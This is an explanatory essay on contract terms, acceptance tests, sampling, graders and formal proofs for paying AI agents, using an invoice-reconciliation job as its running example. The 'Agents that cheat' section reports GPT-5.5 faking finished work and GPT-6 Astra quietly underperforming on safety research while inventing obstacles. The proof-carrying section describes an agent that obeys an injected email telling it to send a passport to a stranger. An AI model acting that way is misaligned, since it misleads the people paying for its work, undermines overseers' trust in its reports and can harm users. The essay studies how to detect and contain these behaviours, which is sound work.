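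The outcome depended on the wording "if … then". Coulson contrasts this wording with the contract in a 2015 case between Scottish Power and BP, which required a party claiming relief to send notices and reports. The judge held that a party could get relief without sending them, because the contract never made relief conditional on them. Schedule 14 also requires the client to report promptly on a missed milestone, but it does not clearly make any remedy depend on the report. A UK government contract with Atos, an IT company, is vaguer still, requiring the client to give "sound reasons" for refusing work.

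The DBS case was about compensation for delay, so it does not establish that a client who fails to send a report must pay for bad work. A contract for the invoice job can remove the doubt by stating that the client may withhold the fee only if, within ten working days, it sends the provider the list of lines that failed and the documents for each.

### Retests, partial acceptance and termination

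Software contracts usually allow a system that fails its acceptance test to be tested again. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, sets out standard terms for buying information systems in *Section VIII. Contract Forms and Annexes*. Under these terms, the supplier repairs the defects and the client tests again, as often as necessary. Horizon's contract, reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Pathway Authorities’ Agreement*, had a similar rule but allowed repeat tests only during an acceptance period.

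Open-ended retesting is a poor fit for agents because a provider can rerun its agent at very little cost, while the client's clerk has to spend hours on each new sample. Under Schedule 14, the client can recover the reasonable extra cost of retesting from the supplier. An agent contract should give the client the same right and cap the number of attempts.

MCC's terms also allow the parties to accept a system in parts. The supplier may still need a final certificate for the whole, because parts that work separately can fail together. The wholesaler could accept and pay for invoices month by month, at 25 cents each, and hold back only the disputed foreign-currency ones. But an invoice paid in March and again in April would look correct in both months, so the wholesaler would still need one test across all the files.

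An MCC client can terminate the contract if the system fails its acceptance tests. But if the system missed its deadline because the client did not do its part, the supplier is treated as having met the requirements concerned, so the client cannot terminate on that ground. In the invoice job, this would apply to a client that never handed over 3,000 of the bank records and then complained that the agent had not matched them.

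### When silence counts as acceptance

A client can also avoid paying by never answering. Many contracts therefore provide for deemed acceptance, under which work counts as accepted if the client does not reject it in time. Under MCC's terms, the supplier asks for a certificate once the tests are complete, and the client has 14 days to issue it or explain in writing why not. If the client does neither, the supplier sends a reminder, and the system counts as accepted after three more days without an answer. It also counts as accepted once the client has used it in production for 60 days in a row. Schedule 14 has no such deadline, so a supplier whose client does not answer would have to start a dispute.

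The rule about use would help in the invoice job, because a client can reject the list of 600 errors and still use it to reclaim money. The contract could treat the list as accepted once the client reclaims money on more than, say, 30 lines. A limit of zero would be unfair, since the client sometimes has to write to a supplier to find out whether a flagged line is an error.

MCC's deadline is fair because the silent party ordered the work, agreed to the deadline and got a reminder. With Fin, Intercom's AI support agent, the silent party is the customer, a member of the public who wrote to the client for help. Intercom currently counts a resolution if, after Fin's last answer, the customer "either confirms the answer was satisfactory" or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". The customer agreed to no deadline and probably doesn't know that leaving the chat leads to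 a 99-cent charge.

Intercom says it charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human. On the phone, where the price is $1.99, a call counts as resolved if Fin has given at least one answer and the line then drops for any reason. Intercom does not charge if the caller asked for a person.

In text conversations, the rules on that last point conflict. Under one passage, Intercom doesn't charge if a customer asks for a human "at any point". Another covers conversations that a member of the client's staff has joined. Yet Intercom charges for a resolution if the customer asks for a person, the client has set Fin to collect information first, and the customer then stops replying. A client and Intercom could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether the client owes the 99 cents.

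There is still a good argument for counting silence as a resolution. Many people who get a useful answer close the window without saying thanks. If only confirmed resolutions counted, Intercom would go unpaid for good work and would have to charge more for the rest. The client can also read each billed conversation.

But if silence counts as acceptance, the provider earns 99 cents when a customer gives up and nothing when the customer asks for a person, so the provider would profit from an agent that makes human staff hard to reach. Clients can limit this by setting their own rules for when Fin must hand a customer over to a person.

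A better arrangement would provisionally count a customer's silence as a resolution, then check a sample. Suppose Fin has 10,000 assumed resolutions in a month, worth 9,900 dollars. The client contacts 200 of the silent customers, and 140 say they got the help they needed. The client then pays for 70% of the resolutions, or 6,930 dollars. With a sample of 200, the true share could easily be six points higher or lower, a difference of about 600 dollars. People who ignored a chatbot may also ignore a survey, so the parties might do better to count how many silent customers contacted the client again within a week, through any channel.

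### Behavior contracts

Software engineers have begun to write acceptance criteria specifically for agents. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a "behavior contract", a document that sets out what an agent must do, what it must never do and when it should decline to answer. It isn't a legal agreement. The idea comes from Design by Contract, a programming method that states what must be true before and after a piece of software runs. Song writes a behavior contract as *b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*), and the five parts could look like this for the invoices:

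- *C* is the context: what the agent may access and what evidence it needs. It can read the invoices, the bank records and the client's list of discounts and billing arrangements.
- *I* is the input that starts the job, here the 40,000 lines.
- *A* is the set of acceptable outcomes. The agent marks each line as "correct", "error" or "cannot tell" and names the documents it relied on. It may work through the lines in any order.
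- *V* is the verdict, a procedure that returns pass, fail or indeterminate. It combines fixed checks by a program, such as whether the cited documents exist, with judgments by an AI model. The work has to pass both.
- *G* is the set of limits. The agent must finish within 24 hours, stay within a computing budget and never send records outside.

The "cannot tell" option matters most for the invoice job. Song gives the example of a program that has to find 600 kilowatts of power across two data centers. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the record for the other is missing. A program written in a common way treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. A program that follows the behavior contract reports that it lacks evidence and names the site whose record is missing. Similarly, an agent that finds no record of a 3% discount has not established that there was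 no discount. It should report that the payment is 30 dollars short and that no document explains why.

An agent could abuse this option by answering "cannot tell" on every line. Song therefore separately counts cases where an agent declined to answer despite having the evidence. A payment contract also needs a cap on indeterminate verdicts, because Song leaves them out of the score for ordinary quality rules. If 250 of 300 checks came back indeterminate, the other 50 would prove little.

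Because an agent may behave differently each time, Song runs every test case *k* times, usually three to five, and a case passes only if all *k* runs do. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time will succeed five times in a row about 90% of the time, if the runs are independent. For safety rules, every case must pass every run. Even this strict standard can miss a fault. An agent that leaks private data in one run out of 100 has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test with 20 cases and five runs of each.

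The evidence for the method is thin so far. One of the two case studies contains no AI model. In the other, an edited agent's overall score rises from 91% to 93.5% even though it approves three product reviews that contain personal data, but Song says these figures are invented for illustration. The method is also meant for a company that controls its own agent, so a client and a provider would have to attach a numbered version of the document to their legal contract and both approve any change. Song also forbids a system that improves an agent from altering the criteria the agent has to meet, which would protect the client.

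### Sampling 40,000 invoices

Suppose a program draws 300 of the 40,000 lines at random, a clerk checks them, and the client accepts the work if the agent got at most three wrong. The agent gets a line wrong if it flags a correct payment or misses an error. At a dollar a line, the check costs $300.

Let *p* be the share of all lines that are wrong. The chance that exactly *k* of the 300 sampled lines are wrong is

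C(300, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* lines out of 300. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of finding no wrong lines is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22.2%. The chance of finding exactly one is 300 × 0.005 × 0.995²⁹⁹, or 33.5%. Adding the chances for zero to three gives the chance that the work passes:

| Wrong lines in the sample | If 0.5% of all lines are wrong | If 2% of all lines are wrong |
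|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Work passes | about 93% | about 15% |

The formula treats the draws as independent, which makes almost no difference when the sample is less than 1% of the lines. It also assumes that the clerk judges every line correctly.

If the parties regard 0.5% as good work and 2% as bad, the test can go wrong in two ways. Good work fails about 7% of the time, a false rejection that costs the provider its fee. Bad work passes about 15% of the time, a false acceptance that costs the client. Statisticians call these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. Moving the threshold shifts the risk from one party to the other:

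| Wrong lines allowed | Good work refused | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% |
| 4 | 2% | 28% |
| 5 | under 1% | 44% |

A client that insists on a limit of one would refuse nearly half of all good work. Checking more lines reduces both risks. With 600 lines and a limit of six, good work fails about 3% of the time and bad work passes about 4%. The extra checking costs 300 dollars, which seems well spent on a 10,000-dollar job.

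If good work can be retested on a fresh sample, it fails both times in fewer than one case in 200. But a provider could also resubmit bad work unchanged and hope that the next sample contains fewer errors. If the sample size stays at 300, bad work's chance of passing rises from 15% with one attempt to 27% with two and 38% with three. Charging the provider for each retest discourages this, as does using a larger sample the second time. The sample must also be new, or the provider could correct only the errors that the clerk caught.

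This test is a poor check on the 600 flagged lines. When the client reviewed 30 of them, nine were not errors. If the same share held for all 600, the list would contain 180 false alarms, but that is only 0.45% of the 40,000 lines. An agent that made no other mistakes would pass about 95% of the time, even though three in ten of the lines it flagged were false alarms. The client therefore needs a separate test of the flagged lines, such as the limit of ten false alarms in 100.

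The program must draw the sample after delivery. A provider that knew the 300 lines in advance could have a person check them in ten hours and run a cheap model on the rest. The client should not control the draw either. Suppose the agent got only 40 lines wrong, a fifth of the number the parties consider good, and the client has found them all. About one starting number in 4,400 produces a sample containing at least four of them. A laptop can try that many in seconds, and the client could then present the result as a random draw. Using a lottery result published after delivery as the starting number prevents both kinds of cheating, if the contract also fixes the program and the order of the lines.

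Finally, the client has to list legitimate exceptions before the work starts. Suppose one supplier always bills in two halves, the client forgets to mention it, and the agent misjudges all 400 of that supplier's invoices. If 200 other lines are wrong, these 400 raise the error rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the chance of passing falls from 93% to 34%. The provider would probably lose its fee over something that only the client knew. A dishonest client could also wait for the sample and then claim to remember a few discounts agreed by phone. The contract should therefore require the clerk to judge every line by the original list. If the client later discovers a real omission, it can pay the provider to run those invoices again.

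## How far tests and graders can be trusted

The sampling test for the invoices works only if the clerk knows the right answer for every line. If an invoice is for 1,000 dollars and the payment is 970 dollars, the clerk can judge that line only if the client's list mentions the discount. Software testers have the same problem. They can easily run a program, but someone has to know what it should have produced.

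### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of attempts to use language models as oracles, illustrates the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester has to know that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400.

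Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs whose correct output nobody knows or could work out with reasonable effort. Compilers, simulators and search engines can be like this, according to *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022). For example, nobody has a list of the correct results for a web search.

*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) summarizes a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues that divides oracles into specified, derived and implicit ones, and also covers cases with no automatic oracle. In the invoice job, the client's list of discounts is a specified oracle because it states the rule. Last year's reconciliation could serve as a derived oracle. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the job, since an agent that crashes or returns an empty file has failed whatever the task was. A discount agreed by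 phone has no automatic oracle, so someone has to ask the purchasing manager.

Two people can also have different oracles for the same program. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) criticizes much of the literature for assuming there is only one. The client and provider therefore have to choose one, such as the list the client hands over at the start, and put it in the contract.

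### Checking without the right answer

Testers can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential testing and metamorphic testing as the most influential methods for this. Property checks are simpler than either.

Differential testing runs two independently written versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. If one leap-year function returns "true" for 1900 and another returns "false", one of them is wrong, but if they agree, both may still be wrong. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year because its developers kept an error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, so that files would stay compatible. Comparing the two programs would not have revealed that error. For the invoices, the client could hire two agents and have the clerk check only the lines on which they disagree. But both agents would probably flag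 the 3% discount, so the clerk would not check it.

A property check tests whether an answer has a property that every correct answer must have. Every run of 400 years contains exactly 97 leap years, so a function that counts 100 is wrong. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, gives the example of a cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1. If a program returns 4.2, the result is wrong, whatever the correct value is. In the invoice job, the payments that the agent matched and left unmatched must add up to the total in the bank records. If the sum is 12,000 dollars short, the agent has failed to account for some of the money.

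Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so a correct function gives the same answer for 1900 and 2300. A function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 passes this test, because it wrongly returns "true" for both years. The property check would catch this error, which is a reason to use more than one method.

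### Planting errors among the invoices

Metamorphic testing can help the client find out how many double payments the agent missed, which the client could not do before. After delivery, a program copies the files, picks 100 invoices that the client paid once, and adds a second payment for each to the copy. The same agent then processes the copy. It should flag everything it flagged the first time, plus the 100 planted payments. Nobody has to judge the planted payments, because the program recorded which ones it added.

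Suppose the agent finds 80 of the 100 planted errors, and the client has confirmed 120 double payments from the agent's original list. If real double payments are as hard to find as planted ones, there are about 120/0.8 = 150 real ones, and the agent missed about 30. This estimate is rough because, with 100 planted errors, the agent's true detection rate could be anywhere from 71% to 87%, which would mean between 18 and 49 missed payments. It is still much more informative than a random sample of 300 lines, which would contain none of the 30 missed payments about 80% of the time.

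The contract could require the agent to find at least 90 of the 100 planted double payments. An agent that normally finds 95% of double payments would pass about 99% of the time, while one that finds 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. Anyone with the list of planted payments can recount and check whether a rejection on this ground was correct.

The test's main weakness is its assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. In a real double payment, the second payment may come a month later, from another account, with a typo in the supplier's name. The client can make the test more realistic by copying the pattern of double payments it found in earlier years. Planting errors doesn't help with the phone discount, because the agent would misjudge it in both runs.

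### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence that work can pass its tests and still be unacceptable comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source projects. A program grades each repair by running tests, and many AI companies have used the results to show how well their models write code.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of some of these projects whether they would accept the repairs. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. The repairs covered 95 of the tasks and came from five models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had adopted. They did not know who or what had written each repair.

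The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and scaled the models' scores accordingly. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI repairs was still on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests would not be accepted.

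Some of the rejected repairs did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real failures. Others were badly written or ignored the project's coding standards. The contract determines whether a client could refuse to pay for those. If it does not mention style, the provider has delivered what the parties agreed.

The 68% acceptance rate should worry providers, because the maintainers refused about a third of the repairs their own projects had once adopted. If a contract let one such reviewer decide, a provider could lose its fee on a third of its good work. The true refusal rate may be lower, since the maintainers judged old problems without their usual automatic checks. On average, they also rated the human repairs about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many refusals probably concerned details.

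A human programmer could have fixed those details after reading the review, but the agents had only one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. For the same reason, a contract should allow one round of repairs before a rejection becomes final. METR's earlier study was weaker evidence because it covered one model and 18 harder tasks, and the reviewers were METR's staff.

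### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail work that deserves to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions for 82 of them (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

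In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of solving the problem. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

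METR found far fewer wrongly rejected repairs. Its maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found acceptable work on only one. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed and counted tests that could reject good work, whether or not they had done so. METR's sample is also small, and its result is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%.

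OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it had similar problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a human researcher together judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

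If specialists get this many tests wrong, a client and a provider writing tests for one job are unlikely to do better. They can catch some mistakes by trying the tests before they sign. In the invoice job, they could check that an old reconciliation both sides consider good passes, and that a copy with errors added fails. The contract should also say that a test may enforce only written criteria. Otherwise, the client could reject the list because a column is headed "vendor" instead of "supplier".

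OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A published test, or one that many clients reuse, may therefore measure memory as much as skill. A client who wants to know how an agent will handle new invoices should test it on invoices it has not seen.

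### How well human graders agree

Many kinds of work have no automatic test, so people have to grade them, often with a rubric that lists requirements and assigns points to each. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) initially considered using rubrics for *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. They found that work could meet every item in a rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

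They switched to an overall judgment. An evaluator compares the AI's work with a paid professional's, decides whether a reasonable client would accept it, and explains the decision in writing. Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so three take about 34 minutes. At the invoice clerk's wage, that would cost 17 dollars, compared with 633 dollars for the average project, though a specialist evaluator would charge more.

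The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance alone could produce about that much agreement. The best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The evaluators also compared pairs of AI results, choosing the better one or calling them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time on this harder task, compared with 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

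AI agents have since improved a great deal. In a later round of tests, human evaluators accepted 15.8% of the work of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Two evaluators who each accepted work at random at that rate would agree 73% of the time, so 94% agreement would be better evidence that the evaluators share a standard. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

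Agreement was lower in a study of work that was closer to human quality. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, had experts compare AI work with human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts saw no labels, and each comparison took over an hour. A grade *H* was 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts was

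1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|,

so two opposite verdicts scored 0, and a tie against a clear preference scored 0.5. The average was 71%. Experts choosing among the three grades at random would have scored 56%.

Choosing the better of two good pieces of work is harder than deciding whether one is acceptable, so experts may agree more often about acceptance. Even so, 71% agreement is too low for one expert's opinion to settle a large payment. As a rough model, we can ignore ties and assume that each comparison has a right answer and that experts make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability *c*, two of them agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)². Setting this to 0.71 gives *c* = 0.82. A majority of three experts would then be right about 92% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if experts tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if they had all trained at the same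 firm.

### Models as graders

A model can grade work faster and more cheaply than a person. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But it agreed with the experts less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers link to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

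A later test exposed a more expensive problem. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. They adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as human evaluators did. Then they used it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge | Smallest share of the judge's acceptances that humans refused |
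|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if the judge accepted everything the humans accepted, its other acceptances must have been work the humans refused. A client who relied on this judge would have paid for more bad projects than good ones. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a client choose between agents.

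One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. A contract that names a model as evaluator should therefore require a record of the files the evaluator opened. People should also regrade a random sample of the evaluator's verdicts whenever the provider changes to a new model, because a threshold that suited the old model may be far too lenient for the new one.

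Partial credit is another source of error. Epoch AI, a research group, graded agents on tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the following month, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A contract that paid in proportion to a rubric score could give an agent two-thirds of the fee for work the client cannot use. The parties should decide which items are essential, and the client should pay nothing if any of those items fails.

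### Agents that cheat

Besides the errors in tests and graders, an agent can cheat, for example by making unfinished work look finished. GPT-5.5 did this when it submitted a generated picture of the bathroom instead of one made from its 3D model.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a job with many parts. Suppose an agent processes the 40,000 invoices in 40 batches and has an independent 1% chance of cheating in each. The chance that it cheats at least once is 33%. With a 4% chance per batch, that rises to 80%. The client should therefore draw test lines from every batch, and the provider should not tell the agent which lines will be tested. If a test reveals cheating in one batch, the client has reason to doubt the rest, so the contract could make the provider pay for fresh tests on every batch the same agent completed.

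An agent can also do worse work than it is capable of without telling anyone. OpenAI described a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but has not found the exact cause.

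An agent might also do worse work than it can without telling anyone, for example because its training has made it reluctant to help a tobacco company. The provider could then sincerely but wrongly tell the client that its agent did its best. A hidden test would show that the work was poor, but not that the agent could have done better. A metamorphic test could show this by having the agent process a second copy of the invoices with the company's name and products disguised, which should make no difference to the quality. But the client would have to plant about 490 errors in each copy to tell reliably whether the agent misses 16% of them in one and only 10% in the other.

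### Keeping a test hidden and fair

Hidden tests are harder to cheat on, but a provider cannot dispute a rejection based on a test it never sees. The parties can solve this by publishing the pass criterion and hiding only the test cases. In the invoice job, the provider knows before the work starts that its agent must find 90 of 100 planted double payments, but not which payments they are. The client gives the list to a third party before the work starts, and the third party releases it with the result. The provider can then check that each planted payment really was a double payment and recount how many the agent found.

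Planting the errors before the agent's first run is also better than testing it on a second copy afterward, because a provider might use a more expensive model for a run it knows is a test. If the planted payments are there from the start, the agent has to find them while doing the paid work, and the client deletes them from the finished list. A retest needs 100 new planted payments, which a program can add in a few seconds.

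## Proofs, repeated runs and disputes narrowed to one step

Samples and planted errors leave most of the checking to the client. A contract can instead require the provider to supply evidence that is easy to check. If the agent reports that the client paid an invoice twice, it can attach the invoice and the two bank entries. A clerk can then confirm the report in a minute or two, which is far less work than finding those entries among 40,000 lines.

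Several methods rely on this difference by having the party that knows more do the demanding work and produce something the other party can check. This suits some claims better than others. Two bank entries can prove that a double payment occurred, but no short piece of evidence can prove that the agent found every one.

### A contract that checks every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should have to prove, before each action, that the action will not break the contract. The proof is a mathematical argument in a formal language, so a program can check every step. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract lists. It submits a proof with each request to use a tool, and the Airlock carries out the request only if the proof is valid. Otherwise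 the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three rules apply throughout:

- Spending on the trip, including fees, stays within 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

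The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros in escrow. The agency earns the 300 euros once every night has a confirmed booking and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The agency's agent in this example is untrustworthy. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock rejects the call because no qualifying rating is on record. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros. Later it downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and it tries to follow them. The Airlock rejects that call too. Both rejected calls fail because the agent cannot prove a false statement, not because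 the Airlock has detected the commission or the fraudulent email.

The agent also requests its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock blocks the payment. Once the visa arrives, the agent proves that the goal has been reached. The Airlock then pays the agency the 300 euros without needing the family's approval, so the family cannot withhold payment for finished work.

To see what the agent has to prove, write *s* for the state of the records before a call, including the money committed so far, and *s*′ for a state that could follow. A model of the tool, *D*, describes which changes are possible, and *C* stands for the contract's rules. For a call with input *i*, the agent must prove that

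*C*(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′).

The agent cannot see everything, so it must prove this for every *s* that fits what it can see. It must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome, because otherwise a call the model does not cover would pass automatically.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second hotel. According to the booking tool's model, the charge, including fees, cannot exceed the amount in the request. The agent can therefore prove that a booking of up to 1,100 euros is safe. At 1,101 euros, the total might exceed the 2,000-euro budget, so no proof exists. The family does not have to set a limit for each night, and the agent can divide the budget as it likes.

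Anyone with the contract, the request and the proof can test the Airlock's refusals by running the checker again. But the Airlock will still block some harmless calls, either because the agent cannot find a proof in time or because the tool's model allows for a bad outcome that could never happen.

### What the parties still have to assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold at every moment, whatever the agent does. They also prove that such a contract can end in only one of three ways: it never starts, the agent reaches the goal and the Airlock pays out, or the Airlock terminates the contract on the agreed terms. Both results depend on assumptions, and so does any conclusion about the actual trip:

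- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as designed. Both parties can verify which software is running before they sign.
- Each tool's model covers everything the tool can do. If the booking service can add a fee that the model leaves out, the trip may cost more than 2,000 euros despite a valid proof.
- The records match the world. A hotel may confirm a booking on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday.
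- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.
- The rules express what the parties want.

Before signing, the parties can record who is responsible for each assumption. For example, the booking service might promise to honor its confirmations, or the family might accept the risk of a cancellation. This would shorten any later dispute about who pays, although the booking service's promise does not stop a hotel from canceling.

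An Airlock would help with the agent that uploaded bank records to a translation website. The client could make the upload impossible by leaving any tool that allows it out of the contract, rather than searching a log for it afterward. But if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, regardless of the proofs the agent submits. The contract has to either permit this or require the provider to run the model somewhere the client accepts.

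The theorems are strong, but there is no evidence yet of how well the system works in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues list what a trial should measure, including whether agents can find the proofs in time, what a contract costs to write, and how much useful work gets done. They suggest templates and reusable modules for common tasks such as payments. A client with one $10,000 job would need these, because writing a formal contract from scratch could easily cost more than the job.

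### When no formula will do

No formula can express whether a hotel suits a family. When the parties sign the contract, they therefore agree on a procedure that Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. It could be a particular AI model with a particular prompt, or a human reviewer. Its verdict counts as the truth for the purposes of the contract. In the travel example, a model rates hotels from their photos and reviews.

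The agent's proof then shows that the expert gave the hotel at least a 7, but not that the family will like it. This is still better than leaving the question open, because the agency knows in advance whose opinion counts and can look up the result.

Keeping the first answer is essential. If the model gives a bad hotel a 7 or more one time in ten, an agent that could ask ten times, with independent answers, would get at least one passing rating 65% of the time. A hotel can also write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and misleading examples before signing, specifying what evidence it will receive, and stating when new evidence allows a second assessment.

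In the invoice job, the parties could have an expert decide whether the agent's notes are clear enough for a clerk. They have reason to let only a small part of the fee depend on a model's verdict, because the AI judge of freelance projects accepted more bad ones than good ones.

### Proofs have become cheaper

Until recently, formal proofs about software were too expensive for ordinary contracts. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler, took about three person-years to prove correct, and that the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

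AI models can now write such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed. In another Anthropic project, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Mathematicians had been working toward one for years.

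Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, and a client who trusts it does not need to trust the provider or the provider's model.

The proofs for the 123 libraries are narrower than those for CompCert and seL4, so the costs are not directly comparable. They show that certain test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a particular processor and operating system. An invoice program that misread 1,000 dollars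 as 970 without crashing could satisfy a property like this. In a stronger result from the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to the method's published standard, according to OpenNET.

In the invoice job, a client could similarly ask the provider for the matching program along with a proof that it never assigns one payment to two invoices. No client would pay for 20 person-years of expert work to get that proof, but it might be worth asking for if a model could produce it in a few days.

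### Two runs and a referee

Most of an agent's work is too loosely defined to be proved correct, but a provider may still be able to show that it ran the program it promised. Someone else could check by running the program again, but a client with enough computing power to do that might not have needed the provider. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed refereed delegation, a method that lets a referee with very little computing power tell which of two runs was wrong. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying idea, a weak checker facing two competing and more powerful parties, to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues in the 1980s.

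The method uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing any part of the file produces a different code. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the procedure for two parties:

1. Both parties run the same program on the same input, and each sends the referee a hash of the final state of its machine. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, the referee asks both parties for a hash of the state halfway through.
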